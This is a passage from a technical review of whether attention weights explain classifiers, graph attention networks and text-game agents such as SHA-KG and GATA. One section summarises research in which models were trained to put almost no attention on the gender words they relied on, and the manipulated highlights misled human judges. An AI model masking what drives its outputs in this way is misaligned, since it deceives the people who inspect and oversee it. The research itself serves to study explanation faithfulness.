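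Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own. In the simplest, a uniform-weight baseline, they trained the same classifier with all words fixed at equal weight. On two news-sorting tasks, it had F1 scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 1) of 0.960 and 0.934, compared with 0.964 and 0.942 with learned weights. They excluded both tasks from the debate, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

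For the second test, they trained eight copies of each model from different random starting points, or seeds. The weights were surprisingly similar across copies on short film reviews, but varied widely on hospital records of patients without diabetes. The very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those records are therefore less impressive, since ordinary retraining can also produce large differences.

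The other two tests belong together. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary, a complete model that learned to reproduce the original's outputs while keeping its attention weights far from the original's. It had to do so with one set of parameters for all texts. They then gave both models' weights to a much simpler classifier that processes each word without its neighbours, to see whether the weights would help it:

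| Task | F1, learned weights | F1, equal weights | F1, adversary | JSD of adversary's weights | F1, simple classifier using learned weights | F1, simple classifier using adversary's weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.646 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia type | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.938 | 0.576 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.623 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
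| Long film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.615 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On three of the tasks, the adversary scored about as well as the original with weights not far from the maximum JSD. This answers Wiegreffe and Pinter's own objection, because a trained model now produces the opposing weights by itself. On the diabetes task, such a large difference in weights came with a clear loss of accuracy. (A milder adversary kept the original's score of 0.775, with a JSD of 0.409.)

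The results in the last two columns favour attention. The simple classifier did better with the learned weights in every task, and it did badly with the adversary's weights in all but one. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the attention layer learns something real in ordinary training about which words go with which label. That conclusion is reasonable, but it concerns the task more than the model, because weights can mark informative words without showing which of them the original classifier used for a given text.

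Later work found limits to the adversarial method. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that an adversary trained to copy the original model's predictions, including its mistakes, tends to learn the same patterns and therefore similar weights. It adds that a high JSD can't distinguish a misleading explanation from a second valid one. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce different weights for question answering and inference. The finding that weights are easy to replace therefore holds mainly for classifying texts into a few categories.

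### Models trained to hide the words they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, went further and trained models to look innocent. They chose words that a model needed for high accuracy and added a penalty for putting weight on them:

penalty = −λ ln(1 − total weight on the chosen words)

The penalty is 0 when those words have no weight and grows without limit as their share approaches 1. One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians in short biographies. Pruthi and colleagues had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so words such as "she" and "Mr" gave useful clues. These are the results for a recurrent model:

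| Training | Accuracy (%) | Weight on gender words (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender words removed from the text | 93.3 | – |
| No penalty | 96.4 | 50.3 |
| λ = 0.1 | 96.4 | 0.08 |
| λ = 1 | 96.7 | below 0.01 |

The penalised models put almost no attention weight on gender words but kept the accuracy that those words made possible. Three graduate students judged from highlighted biographies whether gender had influenced each prediction. They thought it had for 66 per cent of the predictions with the original highlights and for none with the manipulated ones. They also rated the manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy as the originals, at 2.67 against 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4.

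Pruthi and colleagues traced how the models still used the information, with a task in which pronouns alone determined the right answer. After training, they set the pronouns' attention weights to zero. The recurrent model still classified more than 99 per cent of the texts correctly, because its encoder had copied the information into neighbouring words' vectors. Accuracy fell to about 50 per cent for a model without a recurrent encoder. Under the penalty, that model had instead learned much longer vectors for the pronouns, so a tiny weight still passed on a useful amount of information.

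Pruthi and colleagues' models learned their attention weights while learning their task, and reached full accuracy with almost no weight on words they needed. This bears on the HEX-RL paper's argument that attention weights must reflect what an agent needs because the agent learns them while learning to score. Those models were penalised for attending to the needed words, and game agents are not, so the result doesn't show that SHA-KG or HEX-RL gives low weights to inputs it needs. It does show that a model can perform well with low weights on essential inputs.

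### Weight times vector

An attention layer multiplies vectors by weights and adds up the results, so the size of an input's contribution depends on both. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the length of the whole product, ‖αf(x)‖, where α is the weight and f(x) is the vector after the layer's learned transformations. They applied this measure to BERT, a 2018 language model with 144 sets of attention weights. Earlier studies had found that BERT puts very large weights on a marker that separates two passages, though changing those weights hardly affected its predictions.

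This happens because the marker's vectors are short where its weights are large. The rank correlation between the two was −0.69, so they largely cancel, and the marker adds little to the sum. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so a high weight is not usually offset by a short vector, although vector lengths still vary by about a fifth around their average.

Kobayashi and colleagues also studied translation, where people can check which words correspond. They matched German and English words by the largest weight and, separately, by the longest product. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 per cent with weights and 25.0 per cent with products.

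More recent work confirms the pattern in larger models but qualifies it. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) finds that tokens with large weights but little meaning have vectors 3 to 10 times shorter than typical ones. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that such tokens have almost no effect on the output of several models that process images and text, but do affect it in Gemma-4, where their vectors are of ordinary size. *Contribution Weights* (2026) shows that setting these short vectors to zero makes a language model's predictions worse, because they point in a direction that opposes the other inputs, so length alone can understate an input's influence.

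The calculation is more complicated for SHA-KG because each text has 100 weights instead of one. For example, a text whose vector at two positions is (1, 0) adds (0.9, 0) to the sum if its weights are 0.9 and 0.1, but only (0.1, 0) if they are 0.1 and 0.9. The vector and the average weight of 0.5 are the same in both cases, but the contribution differs by a factor of nine. Multiplying the average weights recovered from SHA-KG's log by the lengths of the text vectors would therefore not correct the display. The weights and vectors must be multiplied position by position before the length of the result is measured.

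For the room description, the quantity to report is the length of M(α₁⊙x₁), where M is the layer that shortens the result of the first round to 50 numbers. For the first sub-graph, the quantity is the length of β₁⊙y₁. Both are on the same scale as Mq, which comes from the full graph and the score, so one chart could show all nine contributions to the vector that the decoder receives. The chart would still show only what enters the decision, not how much each contribution affects it, because large contributions can cancel each other and the decoder may barely respond to some directions.

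### What carries over to SHA-KG

Some of these experiments would be easier on a game agent than on a classifier. SHA-KG's weights on its four texts can be arranged in only 24 ways, so an experimenter could try them all instead of sampling 100 shuffles. Serrano and Smith wanted to test every possible set of removals but had far too many to try. In SHA-KG, there are 15 ways to keep at least one of the four texts and 15 ways to keep at least one sub-graph. That gives 225 combinations, of which 224 remove something. An experimenter could run all 224 for each logged step and find the smallest set of removals that changes the command's probability by a chosen amount.

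The search for opposite weights, however, would succeed automatically. At each position, SHA-KG mixes four numbers into one. The four weights have to add up to 1 and give the same result as before, and two conditions on four weights leave two of them free to vary. Suppose the description, inventory, feedback and last action have the values 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 at some position. Splitting the weight equally between the first two gives 0.5, and so does splitting it between the last two. (A softmax can't reach exactly zero, but it can come as close as needed.)

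Across 100 positions, the first round therefore has 200 numbers that can vary without changing the command. The variant with one weight per text generally has no such freedom, because its four weights would have to reproduce 100 numbers at once. So the full agent's commands never determine its weights uniquely, but this follows from arithmetic, not from anything the agent learned. An informative test would be Wiegreffe and Pinter's version, in which a second agent has to produce the different weights from the game's text.

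Setting a text's weights to zero would also be harder to interpret in SHA-KG than in the classifiers, whose output depended entirely on the weighted sum. If zeroing the feedback's weights changed nothing, the agent might have ignored the feedback or obtained the same fact from the unweighted full graph. Pruthi and colleagues' recurrent model presents the same difficulty. It remained accurate after the zeroing because the information reached the output by another route.

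The model in *BioSync* (2026) is unusually similar to SHA-KG in this respect. It combines four sources (heart rhythm, brain activity, movement and speech) through attention, and a separate linear branch lets them bypass the weights. The mean weights stayed between 0.249 and 0.251, the same narrow range as the average sub-graph weights in SHA-KG's log of "zork1". Yet the effect of removing a source clearly depended on which source was removed, and the rank correlation between weight and effect averaged only 0.07.

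The uniform-weight baseline applies most directly to text-game agents, but Xu and colleagues did not include it in their ablations. Training a new agent with all weights fixed at 0.25 would show whether learned weights improve the score. Fixing the weights at 0.25 in an already trained agent would show whether its commands depend on how the weights vary. These two tests can give different results, since Pruthi and colleagues found that a few models performed better because they had been trained with attention, even after it was switched off.

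Recent results give no general answer about what to expect:

- In *SPD-MetaFormer is what you need for small-data brain decoding* (2026), fixing the weights at equal values changed average performance by at most 0.36 points. The learned weights had been almost equal anyway.
- In a forecasting model tested in *Pooling Helps, Learned Weighting Hurts In-Context* (2026), equal weights in the first block cut the error for Pacific tides by up to 20.5 points, measured against a simpler model's error. In a late block, they raised it by up to 3.9.
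- *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses a task in which the network must find the stored item that matches a query. Learned weights reached 100 per cent accuracy, while equal weights soon failed as the keys grew longer.

A text game probably falls between these cases. The useful text changes from step to step, as in a lookup task, but the graph and the score already give the agent much of what it needs. In the second round in "zork1", the average weights are nearly equal, so holding the weights fixed at those averages would probably change little. The effect in the first round is harder to predict because its average weights differ much more.

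Unlike a classifier, which makes one decision per text, an agent trained on reward gives commands that determine what it reads next. Jain and Wallace treated a total variation distance of 0.01 between outputs as negligible. With a difference of that size at every step of a 100-step game, the agents with original and replaced weights would give different commands at least once in about 63 per cent of games (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), even if their random draws were matched as closely as possible. A replacement that looks harmless at single steps could therefore alter the course of play, so an experimenter would need to compare whole games as well.

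Studies of other agents provide some evidence that agents can perform equally well with different attention, and differently with similar attention. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares agents trained by different algorithms on four Atari games. Even at the same score, agents trained by different algorithms differed systematically in how they spread their attention over objects on the screen. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) tests whether matching attention produces matching performance, using robots that act from several cameras and readings of their own position. Robots trained with a camera blacked out coped better with that fault. Adjusting an ordinary robot's attention until its ratios between groups of inputs were within 1 per cent of theirs recovered little of the advantage. The full pattern of weights may still have mattered, but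 a display like SHA-KG's presents ratios between whole groups.

The log has only one set of displays for each game, so differences between seeds have not been measured for SHA-KG. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) ranks inputs to route-planning agents by gradients instead of attention. Agents trained from different seeds had the same top-ranked graph node only about half the time, but they had the same top-ranked family of inputs more often. If attention behaves similarly, retraining SHA-KG may change the ranking of whole texts less than it changes which nodes are yellow in its figure.

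Even if a test succeeded on one game, the result might not hold for others. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) applied one attention mechanism to two kinds of fake-speech detection and compared the attention weights with the effects of removing inputs. The correlation was 0.62 for one kind and −0.28 for the other, though the negative correlation was not statistically significant. SHA-KG has separate networks for different games, and these could differ just as much.

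## What highlighted graph nodes show in graph attention networks and learned graphs

The yellow nodes in SHA-KG's figure come from the weights inside the sub-graphs' graph attention networks, while the eight values printed beside the texts and sub-graphs come from different weights. There are several problems with taking a yellow "gores" to mean that this candy bar mattered for the command, starting with the formula behind the weights.

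### One ranking of neighbours for the whole graph

Veličković and colleagues score each neighbour j of a receiving node i (the node whose vector the network is updating) as follows:

e(i, j) = LeakyReLU(a · [Whᵢ, Whⱼ])

hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors of the two nodes, W is a grid of learned numbers that multiplies both, and the square brackets join the results into one list. The network multiplies this list by a learned list a, position by position, and adds up the products. LeakyReLU multiplies the total by 0.2 if it is negative and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A softmax over the neighbours of i, including i itself, turns the scores into weights. Veličković and colleagues took the score to indicate how important node j's features are to node i, which suggests that the score depends on how well the two nodes fit together.

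It hardly does, as Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021) proved in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* The proof takes only a few lines. Cut a into two halves, a₁ for the receiving node and a₂ for the neighbour:

e(i, j) = LeakyReLU(a₁ · Whᵢ + a₂ · Whⱼ) = LeakyReLU(rᵢ + sⱼ)

The number rᵢ depends only on the receiving node and sⱼ only on the neighbour. For the egg's neighbours, the network adds the same r to each neighbour's s, which doesn't change their order. LeakyReLU and the softmax don't change it either, because both give larger outputs for larger inputs. The neighbours are therefore ranked by s, whichever node is receiving.

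Suppose that an egg, a nest and a tree are all linked to one another, with the following invented values of r and s:

| Receiving node | r | Weight on nest (s = 2) | Weight on egg (s = 1) | Weight on tree (s = 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egg | 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Nest | −1 | 0.599 | 0.220 | 0.180 |
| Tree | −3 | 0.402 | 0.329 | 0.269 |

In the last row, the totals r + s are −1, −2 and −3. LeakyReLU turns them into −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6, and the softmax gives the weights shown. The nest gets the largest weight in every row. The receiving node changes only the size of the nest's lead, and only because LeakyReLU shrinks negative totals. Without LeakyReLU, r would cancel out of the softmax and the three rows would be identical.

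Brody and colleagues call this static attention. In dynamic attention, we could choose any neighbour for each receiving node, and some setting of the learned parameters would make every node attend most to its chosen neighbour.

In a real graph, most nodes are not linked to each other and each node ranks only its own neighbours, so different nodes can still rank different neighbours first. If the tree had no link to the nest, for example, it would rank the egg first. The theorem also applies separately to each layer and each parallel copy of the procedure, so a network with eight copies can have eight different rankings in one layer.

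The repair, which Brody and colleagues named GATv2, changes only the order of the steps:

e(i, j) = a · LeakyReLU(W[hᵢ, hⱼ])

In the original formula, nothing separates W and a, so they amount to a single linear step. GATv2 puts LeakyReLU between them. For example, suppose each node's vector is a single number, either 1 or −1, W produces the two numbers hᵢ + hⱼ and −(hᵢ + hⱼ), and a adds them up after LeakyReLU. Two nodes with the value 1 give 2 and −2, which LeakyReLU turns into 2 and −0.4, for a score of 1.6. Two nodes with the value −1 also score 1.6, and two unlike nodes score 0. Each node's highest scores therefore go to nodes with the same value as its own, which the original formula doesn't allow.

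Brody and colleagues tested the difference with a lookup task. One row of nodes holds letters paired with numbers, and a second row holds only letters. The network has to find the number for each letter in the second row, and the pairings change from graph to graph. The original network could not fit its training examples with one attention head. With eight heads it fitted them but did poorly on new graphs. GATv2 reached 100 per cent accuracy on both training and new graphs with one head, even with 100 different letters.

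### What this means for SHA-KG's yellow nodes

Xu and colleagues cite the original graph attention network and describe no change to its scoring, so the theorem should apply to their figure. If so, a high weight on "gores" mainly reflects a high s for that node. It doesn't show that the network treats the candy bar as especially relevant to the player, the stand or anything else linked to it. If the network also starts from one stored vector per node name, the first layer's ranking after training stays the same for the whole game. The same would apply to HEX-RL's sentences if its software ranks nodes by these weights.

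The graph attention networks also receive only the graph, not the room description, the feedback or the score, although new text can change the graph. Two steps with the same sub-graphs will therefore have the same yellow nodes, even if the agent enters different commands. So the highlights may be no better than the eight displayed values at explaining why the agent switched candy bars between steps 13 and 14 of the "ztuu" log.

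### From weights on links to scores for nodes

In a graph attention network, each weight belongs to a link in one direction, such as from the nest to the egg, rather than to a node. Highlighting nodes therefore requires combining these weights into one number per node, and the description of SHA-KG's figure doesn't include the method Xu and colleagues used.

The choice can decide the result. Take an inventory sub-graph with "you" linked to a lantern, a mask and a candy bar, and suppose that the network has no preferences, so that every node weighs all its neighbours and itself equally. "You" then gives a weight of 0.25 to itself and to each object. Each object gives 0.5 to itself and 0.5 to "you". These are some possible node scores:

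| Rule for scoring a node | "You" | Each object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total weight that others and the node itself put on it | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Same total, without the node's weight on itself | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| Average weight per link, including the link to itself | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Largest single weight on it | 0.50 | 0.50 |

By the second rule, "you" appears six times as important as any object, although the network treats all neighbours alike. The high score comes from the shape of the graph, in which "you" is each object's only neighbour. Sub-graphs of carried objects and of objects in a room tend to have this star shape, so a rule based on totals will often highlight the central node.

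Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, had a related difficulty using attention weights as a baseline. In a network with several layers, a link has a different weight in each layer, and a node's direct neighbour can also be two steps away by another route. It wasn't obvious to them which weights to use, so they averaged each link's weights over all layers.

### What a node's vector contains after mixing

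Averaging over layers also ignores how each layer mixes the nodes' vectors. After one layer with the invented weights above, the egg's new vector is 0.245 parts egg, 0.665 parts nest and 0.090 parts tree. (This leaves out the learned matrix, which multiplies all three, and the nonlinear function at the end.) The vector is still labeled "egg", but most of the mixture comes from the nest.

Suppose the tree node gives the egg node a weight of 0.6 in the second layer. That weight passes on 0.6 × 0.665, or about 0.40, of the nest's original vector and 0.6 × 0.245, or about 0.15, of the egg's. A display that highlighted "egg" because of the 0.6 would name the smaller contribution.

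Mixing helps the agent because it lets the egg's vector include the fact that the egg is in the nest, but it makes the labels misleading. It also means that setting the weights on "egg" to zero in the second layer would remove some information about the nest, while information about the egg could still get through in the nest's vector. Pruthi and colleagues found the same kind of leak in their recurrent text classifiers.

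### Following the weights along their paths

Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, extended this kind of arithmetic to whole networks. They draw a computation tree rooted at the node whose output they want to explain. Each node's children are its neighbours and itself, and the tree has as many levels as the network has layers. The same link can appear at several places in the tree. Their method, GAtt, scores a link by multiplying its weight at each appearance by all the weights between it and the root, then adding up the results.

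In their example, the network has two layers and the target is node 27. The link from node 40 to node 27 has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. The second-layer link leads directly to the root, so it counts for 0.25. The first-layer link feeds node 27's intermediate vector, which has a weight of 0.25 in node 27's second-layer update, so it counts for 0.9 × 0.25, or 0.225. The total is 0.475.

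The plain average of the two weights is 0.575, which isn't very different. But if a more distant link, from node 70 to node 40, had a weight of 0.9 in both layers, its plain average would be 0.9. Only its first-layer weight reaches node 27, through the link with a weight of 0.25, so GAtt would give it 0.9 × 0.25, or 0.225. GAtt would therefore rank the distant link below the direct one, even though its plain average is higher.

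Shin and colleagues then checked whether the scores predict what happens when a link gets weaker. They drew 100 target nodes from each of seven real datasets, including networks of scientific papers linked by citations. They set the score before the softmax to zero for one link at a time, reran the network and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. The table shows the range of correlations between these drops and the links' scores across the seven datasets. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores predict the drops perfectly, up to a change of scale.

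| Network | GAtt | Average over layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, 2 layers | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0.08 to 0.37 |
| Original, 3 layers | 0.69 to 0.87 | 0.05 to 0.31 |
| GATv2, 2 layers | 0.05 to 0.27 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| GATv2, 3 layers | 0.03 to 0.17 | −0.05 to 0.05 |

In the original network, attention weights carry a lot of information about the effect of weakening a link, but averaging them over layers loses most of it. Multiplying weights along the path accounts for part of the improvement. When Shin and colleagues skipped the multiplication and just added up a link's weights over its appearances, the correlation for one dataset, Pubmed with three layers, fell from 0.85 to 0.42.

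They conclude that graph networks with attention are "highly explainable" if the weights are processed properly. Their results support this much better for the original network than for GATv2, where the correlations are low even with GAtt. This might be partly because they weakened links by setting their scores to zero, which doesn't make the weights zero and strengthens any link whose score was negative. The original network shrinks negative scores before the softmax, which limits this effect, but GATv2's scores can be strongly negative.

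GAtt did better with GATv2 on the simpler question of whether weakening a link changes the predicted class. With two layers, it scored between 0.73 and 1.00 across the seven datasets, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of these figures may rest on few cases. On Pubmed, random scores got 0.13 instead of about 0.5, which suggests that very few links changed a prediction there.

The test also somewhat favours GAtt, because it changes attention scores to check an explanation built from attention weights. It doesn't show what would happen if someone changed a node's own features, for example by replacing the egg with a rock.

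### Graphs where the relevant links are known

With artificial graphs, researchers can plant the answer. Shin and colleagues used two such tasks. In the first, which Ying and colleagues had introduced, 80 small house-shaped groups of five nodes hang from a random network of 300 nodes. The model has to tell a node's position in a house, and the correct explanation is the links of that house. In the second, some nodes carry an infection, and the correct explanation for a target node is the path from an infected node to it. The numbers below use the same scale, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect, and measure how well each method's scores separate the correct links from the others in three-layer networks:

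| Method | Houses, original | Infection, original | Houses, GATv2 | Infection, GATv2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAtt | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Attention averaged over layers | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Gradients | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Random scores | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

GAtt beat averaging by a wide margin in every test. On the infection task with GATv2, averaged attention did no better than random scores, although the same weights, combined differently, largely revealed the path. No method was best in every test. FastDnX, which doesn't use attention, scored 0.99 on the houses in both networks but only 0.66 and 0.51 on infections.

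A planted answer describes the task, but a network may solve it in some other way. It might recognise the roof of a house from two links and ignore the rest. An explanation listing only those two links would then be faithful to the network but score lower. GAtt did tend to favour the links nearest to the target within a house, and we can't tell from the score whether this is a flaw in the method or a correct account of the network.

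Text games have no planted answers of this kind. A walkthrough shows which objects the player needs, but not which facts a trained agent used to choose a command. GAtt would also need some adaptation for SHA-KG, whose output isn't attached to a node. The network combines all the nodes of a sub-graph into one vector, which then passes through the second round of attention. Path-based scores could show which links shaped that vector, but they would have to be extended through the later steps to explain the command, and they would omit any information that arrives through the unweighted full graph.

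### Searching for a part of the graph that is enough

GNNExplainer doesn't need attention weights at all. It looks for a small part of the graph from which the trained network still makes the same prediction. Trying every possible part would take far too long, so Ying and colleagues give each link a number between 0 and 1, multiply the link by it, and adjust these numbers step by step to make the following quantity as small as possible:

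−ln P(prediction | reduced graph) + penalty for the size of the reduced graph

The first term falls as the prediction becomes more probable, and the second falls as links disappear. At the end, the software discards links with low numbers and presents the rest as the explanation. A similar set of numbers selects node features. The network's parameters stay the same throughout.

Ying and colleagues report that GNNExplainer improved explanation accuracy by 17.1 per cent on average over the alternatives, and by up to 43.0 per cent on the hardest artificial task. The comparison with attention isn't quite fair, because they had to train a separate graph attention network to get attention weights, so the two methods were explaining different models. When Shin and colleagues applied both to the same networks, GNNExplainer beat averaged attention but lost to GAtt in all four cases.

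The search has a clear advantage over a highlight because it changes the graph and observes the output. If "take egg" keeps its probability when only (egg, in, nest) and two other triples remain, those three were enough for that command. The search can also find links that matter only together, which separate scores for each link can miss. For example, Ying and colleagues mention tasks in which a link is important only if a second path completes a loop.

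However, links can be enough to produce the agent's choice without being the ones it used. If the graph contains both (egg, in, nest) and (egg, in, tree), either might be enough by itself, and the search may return one without showing that the other would also work. Partly removing links is also a problem, because a link multiplied by 0.4 may never have occurred in training.

For SHA-KG, the search would have to reduce each triple in the sub-graph and the full graph together and leave the graph mask fixed, as when removing one of HEX-RL's triples.

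### GATA's learned graph

In the examples so far, fixed rules or a question-answering model supplied the facts, and a node called "egg" at least stood for an egg that the software found in the text. Adhikari and colleagues' agent, GATA (graph-aided transformer agent), learns to write its own graph. It plays cooking games generated by the program TextWorld, in which the player finds a recipe, collects the ingredients and prepares them correctly. At each step, the game lists the possible commands and the agent scores them.

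GATA's "belief graph" is a table of 98,010 numbers between −1 and 1, with one number for each of 10 relations between each ordered pair of 99 things. An entry near 1 for (carrot, is, sliced) would seem to mean that the agent strongly believes the carrot is sliced.

At each step, a part of the agent called the updater works as follows:

Δg = f(previous graph, new text, last action)

h = RNN(Δg, previous h)

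new graph = d(h)

The function f condenses its inputs into a summary of what has changed. A recurrent network uses that summary to update its memory h, and a small network d expands h into the full table. All 98,010 entries in the table are computed from the 64 numbers in h, so entries for unrelated facts can't vary independently the way triples in an ordinary knowledge graph can. Adhikari and colleagues say the belief graphs are technically recurrent hidden states.

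Adhikari and colleagues trained the updater before the agent learned to score, using one of two tasks. In the first, another network had to reconstruct the game's text from the graph and the last action. The second was to tell the real text from text taken from elsewhere. Both tasks reward a graph for containing information about the text, but neither checks that the information is under the right label. They didn't expect the graph to be interpretable, and they note that some of it may reflect grammar. Before visualizing it, they subtracted the average graph over all games and steps to remove such common features.

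GATA reads its graph with six layers of a relational graph convolutional network rather than a graph attention network, so the fixed ranking doesn't apply. The network has learned matrices for the different relations and no attention weights between nodes. However, it mixes information between nodes more than SHA-KG does. Because the graph's entries are continuous, the network treats every node as a neighbour of every other, and information can spread across the whole graph in one layer.

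### Attention in both directions

Attention comes in when GATA combines the graph with the current text. The network computes a similarity for each pair of a word and a node, and then applies the softmax twice, once across the nodes for each word and once across the words for each node. Here is a small invented example:

| Word in the text | Similarity to node "carrot" | Similarity to node "knife" |
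| --- | --- | --- |
| "carrot" | 3 | 1 |
| "sliced" | 2 | 2 |

The attention weight from the word "carrot" to the node "carrot" is 0.88 in the first row, while the weight from the node to the word is 0.73 in the first column. Both weights come from the same similarity of 3, but they differ because each softmax normalizes it over a different set of alternatives. A heat map of GATA's attention would therefore need a label showing whether the weights run from words to nodes or from nodes to words.

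Each word then receives a weighted mixture of node vectors, and each node a weighted mixture of word vectors. Adhikari and colleagues intended the node mixture to direct the agent to things it can currently see, and the word mixture to direct it to words for things in its graph. They believe this is why adding the text improved GATA's results, but their evidence is scores from retrained agents. As in SHA-KG, the weights cover only part of what is passed on, because the network joins each word's own vector to the mixture without any attention weight, along with products of that vector and the mixture. A node's vector has already been through six layers of mixing, so a high weight on "knife" may bring in facts about the carrot.

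### Does the graph hold the facts its labels suggest?

To find out what the belief graph contains, Adhikari and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a known fact from part of a network's internal state. TextWorld's exact record of each game provided the correct answers. To predict which relations currently held between a pair such as the player and the kitchen, the probe used the graph's entries for that pair and the vectors for the two names. The probe was linear, meaning it could only weight and add its inputs, so it couldn't compute complicated facts by itself.

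They trained it on 100 games and tested it on 20 others. Half of the result depends on pairs with a relation and half on plausible pairs without one, such as the player and the kitchen while the player is in the bedroom. These are the shares of test pairs for which the probe got every relation right:

| What the probe read | Pairs with a relation | Pairs without one | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
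| Random numbers | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| The game's true graph | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Memory of a text-only agent | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| GATA, trained to reconstruct text | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| GATA, trained to recognise text | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

With random numbers, the probe always predicted no relation, which is enough for an average of 0.49, so the first column is more informative than the last. The probe recovered about two thirds of the existing relations from GATA's graph, so the graph holds a good deal of information about the game. The graph may lack the rest or store them in a form that a linear probe can't read.

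The text-only agent reached 0.61 with a memory that has no nodes or relations, so most of what the probe could recover didn't require a graph. The gap may even be too large, because if the probe received that memory as a plain vector, the memory could only add the same amount for every pair at a given step. That would make it hard for the probe to distinguish a sliced carrot from an unsliced potato.

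The probe also does little to test whether the relation labels are correct. It reads the entries for all the relations of a pair together and learns how to weight them. If the updater consistently swapped "is" and "in" facts, the probe would learn the swap and score just as well. A good score therefore shows that the information is somewhere in the entries for the carrot, but not that a person could find it by looking up the single entry (carrot, is, sliced). A direct test would compare each entry separately with the true graph, without any training.

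In one example, the real kitchen has a cookbook on the table and a knife on the counter, but the text that the network reconstructed from GATA's graph has the knife on the table and the cookbook on the counter. The text includes all four things but gets the relations between them wrong. The graph may have lost those relations, or the network may have made the mistake when it turned the graph back into text.

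### Holding a fact and using it

Even a perfectly accurate probe would show only what information the graph contains, not whether the agent uses it. Suppose an agent's state consists of two numbers, one for whether the player has found the recipe and one for whether the carrot is sliced, and the command scorer multiplies the second number by zero. A probe could tell with complete accuracy whether the carrot is sliced, but changing the second number would never affect the agent's choice of command.

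Keeping the two apart matters particularly in GATA because its updater learned to preserve whatever helps model the game's text, and Adhikari and colleagues then froze it before the agent learned from rewards. This training encourages the updater to record an empty stove that the text describes, whether or not the stove matters for the recipe. The command scorer therefore had to use a graph that wasn't trained for choosing commands.

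Adhikari and colleagues also found that agents given accurate information don't always use it well. In one set of experiments, they gave some agents only the game's true graph and others both the graph and the text. The agents with only the graph had test scores on average 73.1 per cent better than those of a text-only agent, while the agents with both were only 33.1 per cent better. Agents without the text also did better in three further versions with different pre-training. Adhikari and colleagues suggest that the redundant text confused the agents.

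To test whether the agent uses a fact in the graph, an experimenter could pause a game once the carrot is sliced and change the graph's entries until the probe classifies it as whole. If the agent relies on that fact, the score of "slice carrot" should change. However, the updater computes all the graph's entries from 64 numbers, so changing a few entries might create a graph that it could never produce. Editing the 64 numbers instead would avoid this problem, but would probably change other facts too.

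## Scrambled text and edited game screens: changing what the agent sees

Editing an agent's input has the same problem as editing GATA's graph. The edited version may be unlike anything the agent saw in training, and the agent may react to the strangeness instead of the missing fact. Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, avoided this by training new text-game agents on altered text from the start. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, left their trained Atari agents unchanged and altered the game, so that the game itself drew the new screen.

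### Rooms and commands as codes

Yao and colleagues used DRRN, the agent in the SHA-KG comparison that picks each command from Jericho's list of valid actions. It turns the game's text o into a vector with GRUs and does the same with each listed command a. A further network, g, combines the two vectors into a number Q, which estimates the total future reward for giving that command now:

Q(o, a) = g[f₁(o), f₂(a)]

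A softmax over the Q-values gives each command its probability. Training moves each Q-value towards a target:

target = r + γ × (highest Q-value at the next step)

Here r is the reward that followed the command, and γ is a factor that discounts later rewards.

Besides the ordinary agent, they trained three variants:

- MIN-OB receives only the name of the current location, but still reads the commands in words.
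- HASH receives codes in place of all text, including the commands. A hash function turns a text into a whole number, and a random generator turns that number into a vector. The same text always produces the same vector, but changing one word produces an unrelated one.
- INV-DY reads the full text and has an additional training task, which Yao and colleagues proposed as a remedy.

The living room of *Zork I* contains a rug and a trophy case, but MIN-OB receives only the words "Living Room" and can choose "move rug". HASH receives something like 0x6fc and can choose 0x3a04, which would make the game almost unplayable for a person.

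Yao and colleagues trained each version on 12 games for 100,000 steps and averaged three runs. These are the scores over the last 100 episodes of training:

| Game | DRRN (full text) | MIN-OB (location only) | HASH (codes) | INV-DY (extra task) | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| balances | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 51 |
| deephome | 57 | 8.5 | 58 | 57.6 | 300 |
| detective | 290 | 86.3 | 290 | 290 | 360 |
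| dragon | −5.0 | −5.4 | −5.0 | −2.7 | 25 |
| enchanter | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| inhumane | 21.1 | 12.4 | 21.9 | 19.6 | 90 |
| library | 15.7 | 12.8 | 17 | 16.2 | 30 |
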